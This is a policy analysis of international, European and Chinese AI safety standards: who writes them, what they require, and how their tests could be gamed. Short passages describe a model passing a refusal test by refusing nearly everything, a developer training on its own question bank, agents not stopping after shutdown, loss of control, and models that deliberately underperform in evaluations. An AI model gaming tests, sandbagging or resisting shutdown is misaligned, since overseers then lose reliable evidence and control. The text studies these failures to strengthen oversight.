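A single international safety standard would let developers run one set of tests for every market and let regulators compare the results. With separate regional tests, the same model might get three different scores for its ability to help with a cyberattack, and nobody could tell whether the difference came from the model or the tests. Countries with too few experts to write their own standard could also use the international one. The trade rule would give governments a reason to adopt it.

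The main argument against a common standard is that its text would have to satisfy too many countries. European members want protection for fundamental rights, Chinese members need a text compatible with their content rules, and American members may want neither. A clause that all of them accept will often be too weak for anyone to fail. Any mistakes in a common standard would also spread to every region that used it. If one region relies on a poor test, a better one elsewhere can expose its flaws, but this can't happen if everybody uses the same test. Legal force comes from regional law in any case, so a regional committee can write its text to fit the law that will enforce it.

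Some people would reply that the worst dangers of advanced AI need a single rule because the harm would cross borders. If a model released in one country helps someone make a pathogen, strict standards in a neighboring country offer little protection. This is a strong argument for common rules but a weaker one for an ISO standard, which a lax country can ignore. Governments would have to agree on matching laws or a treaty, and a standard could then provide the test for compliance.

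The cases so far suggest that jurisdictions should share methods but set their own limits. European standards bodies adopted vocabulary and general guidance unchanged, but texts that had to support a legal duty or produce a grade did not transfer as well. Similarly, laboratories in different countries can measure drivers' blood alcohol by the same method even though the legal limits differ.

For advanced AI, the shared part could include a procedure for red teaming and a common set of fields for incident reports. ISO/IEC SC 42 has projects on both, though neither was past the drafting stage in June 2026. A country could still set its limit so loosely that every model passed, but outsiders could compare that limit directly with stricter ones elsewhere, which they can't do while each region measures something different.

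## Who writes the standards

Standards committees don't normally pay the experts who write for them. Employers or grants pay for the experts' work, or the experts cover the cost themselves, so membership depends largely on who thinks taking part is worth the money. Committees differ in how they admit members and in who approves the finished text.

| Committee | How people join | Who leads | Who approves the text |
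|---|---|---|---|
| WG9 of TC260 | An organisation with legal status in China applies | Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | A state authority |
| JTC 21 | A national standards body appoints them | Sebastian Hallensleben (chair in January 2025), with a Danish secretariat | National standards bodies, then the Commission for citation |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | A national institute or liaison organisation sends them | Wael Diab, with an American secretariat | National institutes |

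In JTC 21 and ISO/IEC SC 42, experts in working groups write the standards, and national bodies cast the formal votes. The experts speak for themselves or their employers.

### Two counts of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else takes part. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, according to the European Commission. Outsiders can therefore only estimate who employs the experts.

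Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, estimates who takes part in JTC 21. The Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles or were described as involved in other people's posts, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. They found 143 people, including 54 from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Corporations and consultancies together supplied 78 people, or 55 percent. Most of the European companies had one person each, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

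On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire about the experts' nationality, gender and interests. The European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts in the results.

The European Commission has stated both results at different times. In January 2025, the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority. Since the platform doesn't show employers, that statement was presumably based on an impression rather than a count.

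Much of the gap may come from how people were categorised. The Observatory's article puts 114 people into four categories and leaves 29 unclassified, some of whom are presumably public officials or staff of standards institutes. If all 29 count as outsiders to industry, along with the academics and civil society, outsiders make up 65 of the 143, or 45 percent. The questionnaire had a group for "independents", which a self-employed consultant could reasonably have chosen, while the Observatory would have put the same person under consultancies. Counting seven of the 24 consultants as independents would give outsiders a majority.

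The samples also differ. The Commission said more than 200 experts were registered, so the Observatory missed at least 57. If exactly 200 were registered, including everyone the Observatory found, the true share from companies and consultancies could have been from 39 to 68 percent.

Consultants have more to gain than ministry officials from mentioning JTC 21 in their online profiles, because it advertises the expertise they sell. This is a reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online, though the Observatory saw none. The questionnaire may have been biased in the opposite direction, since a trade union representative leads the task group that sent it out and experts who care about diversity were probably the most likely to answer. The Commission's account gives neither the number of replies nor the response rate.

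Companies were very probably the largest group writing the standards in early 2025. Whether they were a majority depends on how consultants are counted and whom those consultants worked for. A list of participants' employers would settle most of this.

### Drafting and voting in Europe

Headcounts are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people track the drafts and at most five write them.

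A company with branches in several European countries can join the national standards body in each of them. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries make much the same point, then realising they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from one company defend each other's comments while representing different countries. Consensus depends on how many separate interests support or oppose a clause. A convenor, who leads a working group and judges its consensus, may therefore mistake one company's view for the views of seven countries.

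National bodies cast the votes and take their positions from their own committees. The Observatory looked at the French, British and Dutch committees. Industry made up more than half of the French committee, academics 18 percent and civil society 4 percent. Industry also held more than half of the 89 British seats, while civil society held two. In the Dutch committee, industry held 30 of the 52 seats. On these figures, industry is stronger in the national committees than in the working groups, where civil society is more active.

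Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, but can influence it beforehand and choose how firmly to argue for it. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission responded that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. The venue probably helps a large company less than its other advantages do.

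These advantages don't always decide the outcome. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The Observatory reports that a Microsoft employee who had edited that text also became JTC 21's editor on the subject. The members instead agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where the AI Act required, and the Commission later rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. But the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year, which hurt smaller companies waiting for a standard more than it hurt Microsoft.

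Groups outside large industry hold some important posts too. Four organisations that represent small companies, consumers, workers and the environment have special status under EU law but no vote. Small Business Standards leads WG2, which covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer body, ANEC, has experts in every working group, while the environmental body, ECOS, mostly just follows the work. Other active groups include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

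### The Commission's seven observers

The seven Commission officials who follow JTC 21 all come from its digital department, DG CNECT. Five belong to the Regulation and Compliance unit of the AI Office, which supervises how the AI Act is put into practice. The other two are less active. One works on cybersecurity and digital privacy, and the other coordinates standards for digital technologies. None of the seven comes from the AI Office's AI safety unit, although the Commission counts that unit among its sources of technical expertise and the unit's officials helped review the drafts in February 2025.

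The observers may attend plenaries, working groups and task groups, but may not vote or draft. The European Commission says it may check that a standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law, but has no power to interfere with the technical content beyond that. In practice the observers have more influence than these limits suggest, because experts have good reason to listen to an adviser whose institution can later refuse to cite their text.

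The contrast with China is sharp. TC260's chairman comes from the regulator, while European officials advise a committee that others lead.

### China: members and secretariat

WG9's 89 members are organisations, so the figure isn't comparable with the 200 or so individuals in JTC 21. SESEC names five foreign-invested companies among WG9's members: the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm Business Innovation. Membership lets these companies see drafts early and object to them, but gives them little say over whether a standard will be mandatory, which the state decides.

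Foreign companies can also take part in the industrial track, though few seem to. According to SESEC, Siemens was the only foreign company to help develop the first two parts of a national standard on large models, which cover general requirements and testing.

Zhou Bowen's laboratory builds its own AI models and researches their safety. His appointment puts someone with technical knowledge of advanced AI in charge of WG9, which is unusual for a standards committee. It also means that the head of a model developer leads the group writing rules for models. The CAC controls the parent committee, which limits what he could do for developers, or for safety, against the regulator's wishes.

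CESI is the other constant participant. It runs the secretariats of both TC260 and SAC/SC 42 and also helps draft standards. A CESI expert, Lin Ning, chairs the study group that TC260 set up in spring 2026 to follow international cybersecurity standards and promote Chinese proposals.

CESI's many roles make coordination easier, but it will often be judging texts it helped to write. In Europe, the Danish secretariat, the drafters and the Commission's reviewers at least belong to different organisations.

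### ISO/IEC SC 42: experts and posts

More than 100 Chinese experts were registered in ISO/IEC SC 42 in December 2025, according to SESEC. That is roughly one in eight of the 800 or more experts the subcommittee counted a year earlier. They took part in the working groups, six joint groups and two temporary groups. Chinese experts led WG 2, on data, and WG 5, on computing methods, and one was also WG 5's secretary. They had led work on six published standards and were leading work on five more.

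China leads two of the five working groups, a large share for one country, but not the group on trustworthiness. Even with a hundred experts, it has only one vote in a ballot. Its experts have more influence earlier in the process, when a project leader writes the first draft and a convenor decides whether the group agrees.

An officer's nationality can also differ from their employer's. ISO lists the subcommittee's chair under the United States, but Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that the chair worked for the research arm of the Chinese company Huawei. It also found employees of Fujitsu and Nvidia among the convenors, some of whom may have left since.

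There is no good recent count of the interests represented on ISO/IEC SC 42. The Observatory relied on a 2004 study of ISO in general, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 percent. That study is too old and too broad to settle much about AI. People who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the Observatory that SC 42 was less diverse and that large technology companies held nearly all its seats. This is plausible, since the European organisations with special status have no automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC.

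The imbalance carries over to Europe when JTC 21 bases its standards on international ones. More than a third of the standards it was developing in autumn 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. Six of the seven international originals with a named editor had one from a company. A consumer group that joined only JTC 21 would often have been commenting on wording that a company employee had chosen two years earlier in another committee.

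### Developers, safety institutes and safety researchers

Companies that build large models take part in all three systems. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei had people in JTC 21 in early 2025. Alibaba Cloud's experts contribute to the international project on generative AI risks, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services belong to WG9. Corporate Europe Observatory does not name OpenAI or Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that they did not take part, because its count missed many experts and is almost two years old.

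Companies that take part in standards bodies don't necessarily send the people who test their strongest models. The head of Ireland's delegation, for example, was a national standards officer at Microsoft, a job that requires knowledge of procedure and of many technologies. A standards officer can describe what the company already does, but defining a test for whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen takes a different kind of specialist.

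Government AI safety institutes have no liaison seat in ISO/IEC SC 42. The EU's nearest equivalent to such an institute is the AI Office, whose observers come from its compliance unit.

Safety researchers are even harder to trace. Neither count of JTC 21 separates them from other academics, so the 23 academics and think-tank staff could include several people who study dangerous capabilities, or none. WG9 has a clearer link to safety research through its chair's laboratory.

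### What a seat costs

To join JTC 21, an expert normally pays a membership fee to a national standards body and asks for a place in its delegation. Experts typically also pay for their own travel and hotels. According to the European Commission, JTC 21 holds its plenaries in person throughout the year, and the national bodies take turns hosting them.

For most newcomers, the time is probably a heavier burden than the fee. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation ETUC said that gathering her members' comments while also attending meetings was a full-time job. Another participant, from a non-profit, told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months. A leading developer may release several models in that time. People who have been writing standards for twenty years don't face this delay, and they already know the procedural rules.

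The EU partly funds the four organisations with special status. For their standards work on all subjects, it gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million under a different type of grant. The European Commission cites an official evaluation that found EU money mostly offsets these organisations' costs, while the Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be true, because a grant may cover the cost of the meetings an organisation attends but leave it unable to send anyone to the others. ETUC's grant also has to cover work on every product that affects workers.

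A university laboratory or a small AI safety group gets none of this money automatically. It can apply to StandICT.eu, an EU-funded scheme that supports individual experts, or look for a grant that pays for outside specialists. Dornier estimates that following ISO/IEC SC 42 as well would roughly double the work.

In China, the legal status requirement excludes foreign research groups and developers that have no Chinese entity. Members also need time to attend meetings. WG9 held its first two, in Zhuhai and Shanghai, less than six weeks apart.

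### The Ombudsman's inquiry

After publishing its article, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of WG2. It complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July, before it had an answer. In late August the Commission replied that its digital department held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

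In its complaint, the Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under these rules, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, consultants would have to name their clients, and the minutes and working documents would become public. The Observatory also wanted a better balance of interests.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the standards bodies would make choices about protecting fundamental rights as well as technical choices. The Commission had told the Observatory that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

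In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute between an Irish builder and a supplier over crushed stone, the Court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and check that finished standards comply with the law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), two non-profits sought free access to harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified their disclosure, even though the standards bodies sell them.

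In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor and listed the ways it already does so. But it read *Public.Resource.Org* narrowly, arguing that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so drafts, minutes and agendas aren't part of EU law and the ruling doesn't give the public access to them. It added that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On this reading, the public gained a right to the text of EN 18286 in October 2026 but still has no right to learn who wrote it.

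The Commission also defended the role of industry. It said that turning a legal duty into a technical specification requires people with highly technical skills and industry experience, and that companies are the main users of these specifications because they want the presumption of conformity. Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose their knowledge.

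The point about expertise is strong, particularly for advanced AI, because the companies that build the best models hold much of the knowledge about how they fail. The point about users is weaker, because someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system will never read the standard but has as much at stake in it as the company that does. The argument about conflicts of interest answers only part of the complaint, since a committee can publish its members' employers and clients without excluding anybody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. They earn money by selling standards, and publishing a list of names seems unlikely to reduce sales.

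Anjinho wasn't fully satisfied either. In an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but asked for a meeting before 16 June. She noted that the Court had left open whether the public interest also covers minutes and lists of participants. She also wanted to know whether the Commission had any legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

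In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of their texts was meaningful, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions.

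Two days later the European Ombudsman announced the outcome under a headline about asking the Commission to enhance transparency. The Observatory got official support for more openness but no finding against the Commission, and an Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind anyone, so the headline, though accurate, could wrongly suggest that the Observatory had won. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) discusses the Commission's October proposal, which would replace the 2012 law on European standards. EU legislators could go further than the Ombudsman and use the proposal to require the standards bodies to publish who their experts work for.

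## What the published texts require

The standards published so far contain mostly process requirements. Few clauses state a result that an AI system must reach in a test. The clearest example is in a Chinese standard on generative AI, and it mainly concerns banned content. Interface requirements are even rarer outside China's agent interconnection series.

### What EN 18286 makes a company set up

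EN 18286 is the only standard so far that gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The public enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), shows what the standard requires. The working group revised the draft after receiving more than a thousand comments, so some clauses of the published edition may differ.

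The draft uses "quality" in an unusual sense, to mean compliance with the AI Act. In ISO 9001, the general quality standard that many factories follow, the term includes what customers expect.

To follow the draft, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, writes a strategy for complying with the Act. Its top management adopts a quality policy and assigns responsibilities, and one specific role must be responsible for approving the measures against risk. The company also needs procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the software, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It documents all this for auditors and regularly reviews whether its quality management system works.

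The company must also test its software before selling it, using documented methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but it chooses the limits itself. One company could allow a gap of 1 percent between the scores of equally qualified men and women, another could allow 10 percent, and both could satisfy the clause. The tests still have to show that the software meets the Act's requirements, and an authority could object to a lax limit, but the standard would not give the authority a number to cite.

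The firmest clauses concern serious incidents. A provider must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within 10 and any other serious incident within 15. The draft doesn't specify when these periods begin, but under the Act they begin when the provider becomes aware of the incident. These are still process requirements, since they apply after the harm, but a company that reports a death on day 12 has plainly failed to comply.

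Other clauses in the draft are not binding, and a provider could comply without following them. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, a provider *should* consider consulting the people its system affects, and it *can* set up a confidential channel for employees to report concerns.

Annex ZA sets out which legal duties the draft covers. It lists all thirteen points of Article 17(1) on quality management, Article 72 on monitoring after sale, and the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation. It marks Article 17(2), which makes the duties proportionate to a provider's size, as not covered. The draft covers risk management only if the provider also has a system that complies with Article 9, and the European standard for risk management isn't finished.

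The annex to EN 18286 doesn't list the Act's articles on data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company could therefore follow the standard fully and gain no presumption that its software for ranking applicants meets the Act's accuracy requirement.

### The Commission's checklist

CEN, CENELEC and the European Commission agreed on the checklist for harmonised standards as a guide for outside consultants, but Commission officials apply it themselves for the AI Act. According to the Commission, the checklist calls for standards that are clearly worded, have reproducible tests, focus on the product, and fit EU law without interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.

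The focus on the product makes sense because a company's size, staff and compliance department don't determine whether its product is good.

EN 18286 fits that criterion poorly because it is a standard for running a company, and its draft has subclauses called "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission cited the standard anyway, so the Commission presumably sets the criterion aside when the legal duty itself falls on the company.

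The other criteria are harder to dismiss. The draft's list of data operations, from acquisition to retention, follows Article 17 almost word for word, so it adds little to the law. The draft also requires the provider's tests to be reproducible but contains no test of its own. Two laboratories could repeat the provider's test and get the same result without learning whether the test was a good one.

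The Commission's researchers had hoped for more from the standards as a whole. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* calls for requirements on AI systems and products, to complement existing international texts, which focus on organisations. A document containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity, and the paper says a long list of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive". The researchers also want tests of whether human oversight prevents harm, with human participants where necessary.

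Even so, they accept that no standard can set an accuracy metric and threshold for every high-risk system. They propose that standards set criteria for choosing a threshold and require the provider to show that its choice works. This could be a reasonable compromise if the criteria are strict. For example, a standard could require hiring software to make no more errors than experienced recruiters do on the same applications. The threshold would vary by product, but the provider couldn't simply pick a convenient one.

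JTC 21's work on accuracy and robustness will show whether the committee writes anything that strict. EN 18286 is a poor guide because its subject left little room for performance requirements.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC 42001 is also a standard for managing a company, and the European draft borrows from it. One clause, on recording failures to comply, is identical in both. A table in the draft pairs most of the main clauses but shows no counterpart for the legal compliance strategy or the clause on operation, which includes monitoring after sale and incident reports.

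ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and have its management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where data came from, and the organisation may leave out any of them if it explains why. Independent certifiers can check whether the organisation meets these requirements, and one that never carried out an internal audit should fail. But the standard sets no limit for any AI system, so two companies with the same certificate could sell products that differ greatly in safety.

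ISO/IEC TS 8200, a Technical Specification from 2024, covers the controllability of AI systems, meaning that a person or another outside agent can intervene in a system while it is running. It addresses whether an operator can observe and change the system's state, how control passes from the system to the operator, what resources the handover takes and how to verify that it works. Of the published international texts, it comes closest to addressing the concern about losing control of AI.

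The framework covers many kinds of automated system, so it can hardly set one maximum handover time. Half a second may be too long for a self-driving forklift, while an hour may be fine for a program that plans next week's deliveries. Somebody has to add the limit for each use. The approach also works best when an operator can read the system's state from a few instruments, but an AI agent's state may include thousands of lines of generated text and several unfinished tasks in other companies' software.

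### China's limit on bad answers

GB/T 45654, TC260's standard for generative AI services, contains a performance requirement. The standard took effect in November 2025 and supports the registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion. The final text, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), combines procedures, features and numerical limits.

Many clauses are process requirements. For example, a company must train and assess the people who label its data, and nobody may review their own labels. Some clauses are too vague for a company to fail, such as the duty to combine Chinese and foreign training data "reasonably". Others concern features anyone can check. A user, for instance, should need no more than four clicks to keep their inputs out of training.

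A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of the source's content is "illegal and unhealthy". The assessment method in an appendix also calls for a manual check of at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images. Of the items checked, 96 percent must be acceptable.

The main limit is that at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks listed in another appendix. This is stricter than it sounds because the limit applies to the model's output before the service filters it, and the test questions deliberately cover the 31 risks. A model that fails on 10 percent of them would give far fewer bad answers to people asking for recipes or help with spreadsheets.

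A company could pass such a test by making its model refuse nearly everything, so the standard requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The assessment method has a bank of at least 500 questions for each kind. Those the model should answer cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system and its "heroic martyrs".

DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, so having developers on a committee doesn't always keep numerical limits out of its texts. The regulator wanted such limits, which probably helped.

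For advanced AI, the list of risks matters more than the pass rate. Seventeen of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values" or discrimination, and most of the others concern business ethics, privacy, reputation and similar interests. None specifically covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control, although an assessor could classify instructions for a weapon under terrorism or national security.

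The test is also weak because the company builds the question bank itself. The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions during training to optimise the model, then test it again. If a company used the same questions for its assessment, it could pass by teaching its model the answers. An assessor could avoid this by bringing new questions. CSET's broader concern is that competition between Chinese developers and the speed at which they release models may make the stricter measures hard to enforce.

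### How often a bad model passes

The assessment uses 1,000 test questions, according to a guide by the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions. A model therefore passes with up to 100 bad answers. If a share *p* of its answers is bad and each answer fails independently, the chance of exactly *k* bad answers is

C(1000, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(1000 − *k*),

where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 1,000. Adding this up from *k* = 0 to *k* = 100 gives the chance of passing.

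| True rate of bad answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The test separates models well. A model slightly worse than the limit has about a one in six chance of passing, and one at 12 percent almost always fails. Real tests are somewhat less precise because answers to similar questions tend to fail together.

Allowing retakes would weaken the test. If a company could draw five separate samples and report the best one, a model that gives 11 percent bad answers would pass about 60 percent of the time without any improvement.

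A bigger problem is that every bad answer counts the same. Instructions for making a nerve agent would lower the model's score by one point out of 1,000, and so would an unflattering remark about people from Henan. A model could also pass while failing every question on some types of risk. The smallest permitted question bank has 2,000 questions, and a type of risk such as incitement to separatism needs only 50 of them, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 questions on it. A model that failed every question on three such types, and answered everything else well, would give about 75 bad answers and pass comfortably.

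The separate refusal test doesn't fully close this gap. It uses 300 questions from a bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. In a bank of 500, one type of risk may have as few as 20 questions. A model that would answer all 20 and refuse the rest would still pass about 95 percent of the time.

### Why sampling misses rare failures

Even if a committee wrote a much stricter standard, with 1,000 questions about dangerous weapons and no bad answers allowed, a model that passed could still be dangerous.

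If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. For large *n*, this rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *n* trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

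A model that answers 1,000 test questions without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If people asked a popular service 100,000 such questions a year, that model might give up to 300 dangerous answers. A model that fails once in 10,000 questions would pass the test about 90 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an assessor would need three million questions without a failure.

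Some products couldn't be tested this many times, but a computer can ask a model three million questions. Marking the answers is harder, because people can't read them all and another model would have to do it. If that model missed half of the dangerous answers, the assessor would need twice as many questions, and measuring how many it misses is hard without a large collection of known dangerous answers.

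The rule also depends on the test questions resembling the questions people will ask. This roughly holds for ordinary mistakes, but not for someone who wants to build a weapon, who will rephrase the question until something works and may then share the wording with others. Their chance of success depends on the model's worst weakness, which a random sample of questions can easily miss.

Sampling is still worth requiring. It works well for common failures, and it can quickly show that a model is unsafe, since one dangerous answer is enough. But a committee that wants to show that a severe failure is very unlikely needs other evidence, such as whether the model has the dangerous knowledge at all, or what experts achieve when they spend weeks attacking it.

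### Labels, grades and scores

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (GB 45438, 2025) is a mandatory standard that has applied since September 2025. It has separate clauses for explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in a file's data. The letters of an explicit label on a picture must be at least 5 percent as high as the picture's shortest side.

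The visible label is close to a performance requirement, since anyone can check its size with a ruler. The hidden label is an interface requirement, because a social media platform can read labels from different AI services only if the labels share a format. A company can fail to meet either requirement. Labels probably reduce accidental deception, but a fraudster can crop the visible one, remove the hidden one, or use a model that adds neither.

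Two voluntary standards provide measurements rather than limits. GB/T 46347 grades how well an organisation manages AI risk and how risky its product is. The second part of GB/T 45288, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), gives metrics and test methods for how well a large model understands and generates content. A buyer could turn either into a requirement by demanding a minimum grade or score. However, a model that scores higher under GB/T 45288 is more capable but isn't necessarily safer.

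### Stopping an agent

TC260 is drafting a mandatory standard on agents, with clauses on human intervention and emergency shutdown. The effect of these clauses will depend on whether the drafters attach tests to them.

A company could satisfy a clause that only required an emergency stop by adding a button that closes the conversation but doesn't cancel a payment the agent has already scheduled. A performance requirement would state what must happen after somebody presses the button. For example, the agent might have two seconds to stop starting new actions and cancel every scheduled one, and have to do so in each of 300 trials on tasks the company hasn't seen. If it passed every trial, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The agent could still sometimes fail to stop, but this would be much better evidence than the presence of a button.

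Human intervention is harder to test because it depends on people. Many agents ask for permission before they delete files or spend money, and users who see forty such requests a day may stop reading them. If the standard requires only that the agent ask, the company can comply even when users approve everything. A laboratory could mix a few harmful requests into a day of ordinary ones and measure what share of the harmful ones users reject, and the standard could set a minimum for that share.

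### The texts against the three tests

The table applies the three tests of a meaningful requirement to each text as a whole, so individual clauses may do better or worse. The entry for EN 18286 is based on its enquiry draft.

| Text | Main kind of requirement | Could a developer fail it? | Can an outsider check it? | Does meeting it lower risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Process | Yes, by lacking a procedure | Auditors and authorities can, the public can't | Probably somewhat, in high-risk uses |
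| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Yes, though it may justify leaving out controls | Certifiers can | Uncertain |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Process | Hardly, until somebody adds limits | Yes, with access to the system | Probably for machines, less clearly for agents |
| GB/T 45654 | Process and performance | Yes, with too many bad answers | Yes, if the assessor brings new questions | Yes for common bad answers, little for rare and severe ones |
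| GB 45438 | Performance and interface | Yes | Yes, from the file itself | Somewhat, for deception |
| GB/T 46347 | Process, with grades | Only if a buyer sets a minimum grade | Partly, from the company's evidence | Uncertain |
| GB/T 45288, part 2 | Test methods | Only if a buyer sets a minimum score | Yes | Not directly |
| Agent standard (draft) | Process and product features | Depends on the final limits | Yes for shutdown, with difficulty for human control | Yes, if the stop works in practice |

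GB 45438 does best, but the harm it addresses is modest. GB/T 45654 comes second and would be fairly easy to improve. TC260 could keep the overall pass rate and add a separate limit for each severe type of risk, tested with questions the company has never seen. If an assessor asked 50 questions about one type and allowed no bad answers, passing would put the failure rate for that type below about 6 percent. This test would catch a model that fails every question on a subject, but would still miss most models that fail on one question in a thousand.

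## Rules for the most capable models

Most of the detailed rules on the worst dangers of advanced AI, such as help with weapons or a model that escapes human control, come from outside the standards committees. Independent experts wrote the EU's rules for the European Commission. In China, a state-backed laboratory and a small safety organisation wrote a framework. In the United States, a federal centre publishes voluntary guidance, and California requires large developers to write and publish their own rules.

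### The EU's safety chapter and its drafters

The EU's Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for makers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm linked to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

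Thirteen scientists led the drafting of the whole Code over eleven months, according to *From Code to Compliance*, a study by the think tank interface. More than 1,000 people from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed through workshops and written comments on four versions. Nine of the 13 were responsible for the safety chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists all nine, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The third draft had 16 safety commitments, according to the European Commission, and the final version of 10 July 2025 has ten.

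The participants had no vote, so a company could argue against a clause but couldn't help block the text, whereas national bodies can help block a standard. Because the Code is voluntary, the drafters needed a text that developers would be willing to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused in July 2025. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

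The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the nine drafters, who had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter. They warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the most advanced, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or add other criteria. If the threshold stays where it is, smaller companies will have to follow a process designed for the largest developers, which will give them a good reason to lobby for a weaker process.

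### What a provider has to do

A provider that signs the Code must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

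For each of the four dangers, the provider must define measurable tiers of capability, with at least one higher than anything the model has reached. One tier for cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The provider tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead.

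The chapter requires testers to try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse it, and to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Testers must have enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as adequate for most risks and methods. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. A provider can skip this step if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that went through the full process, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified.

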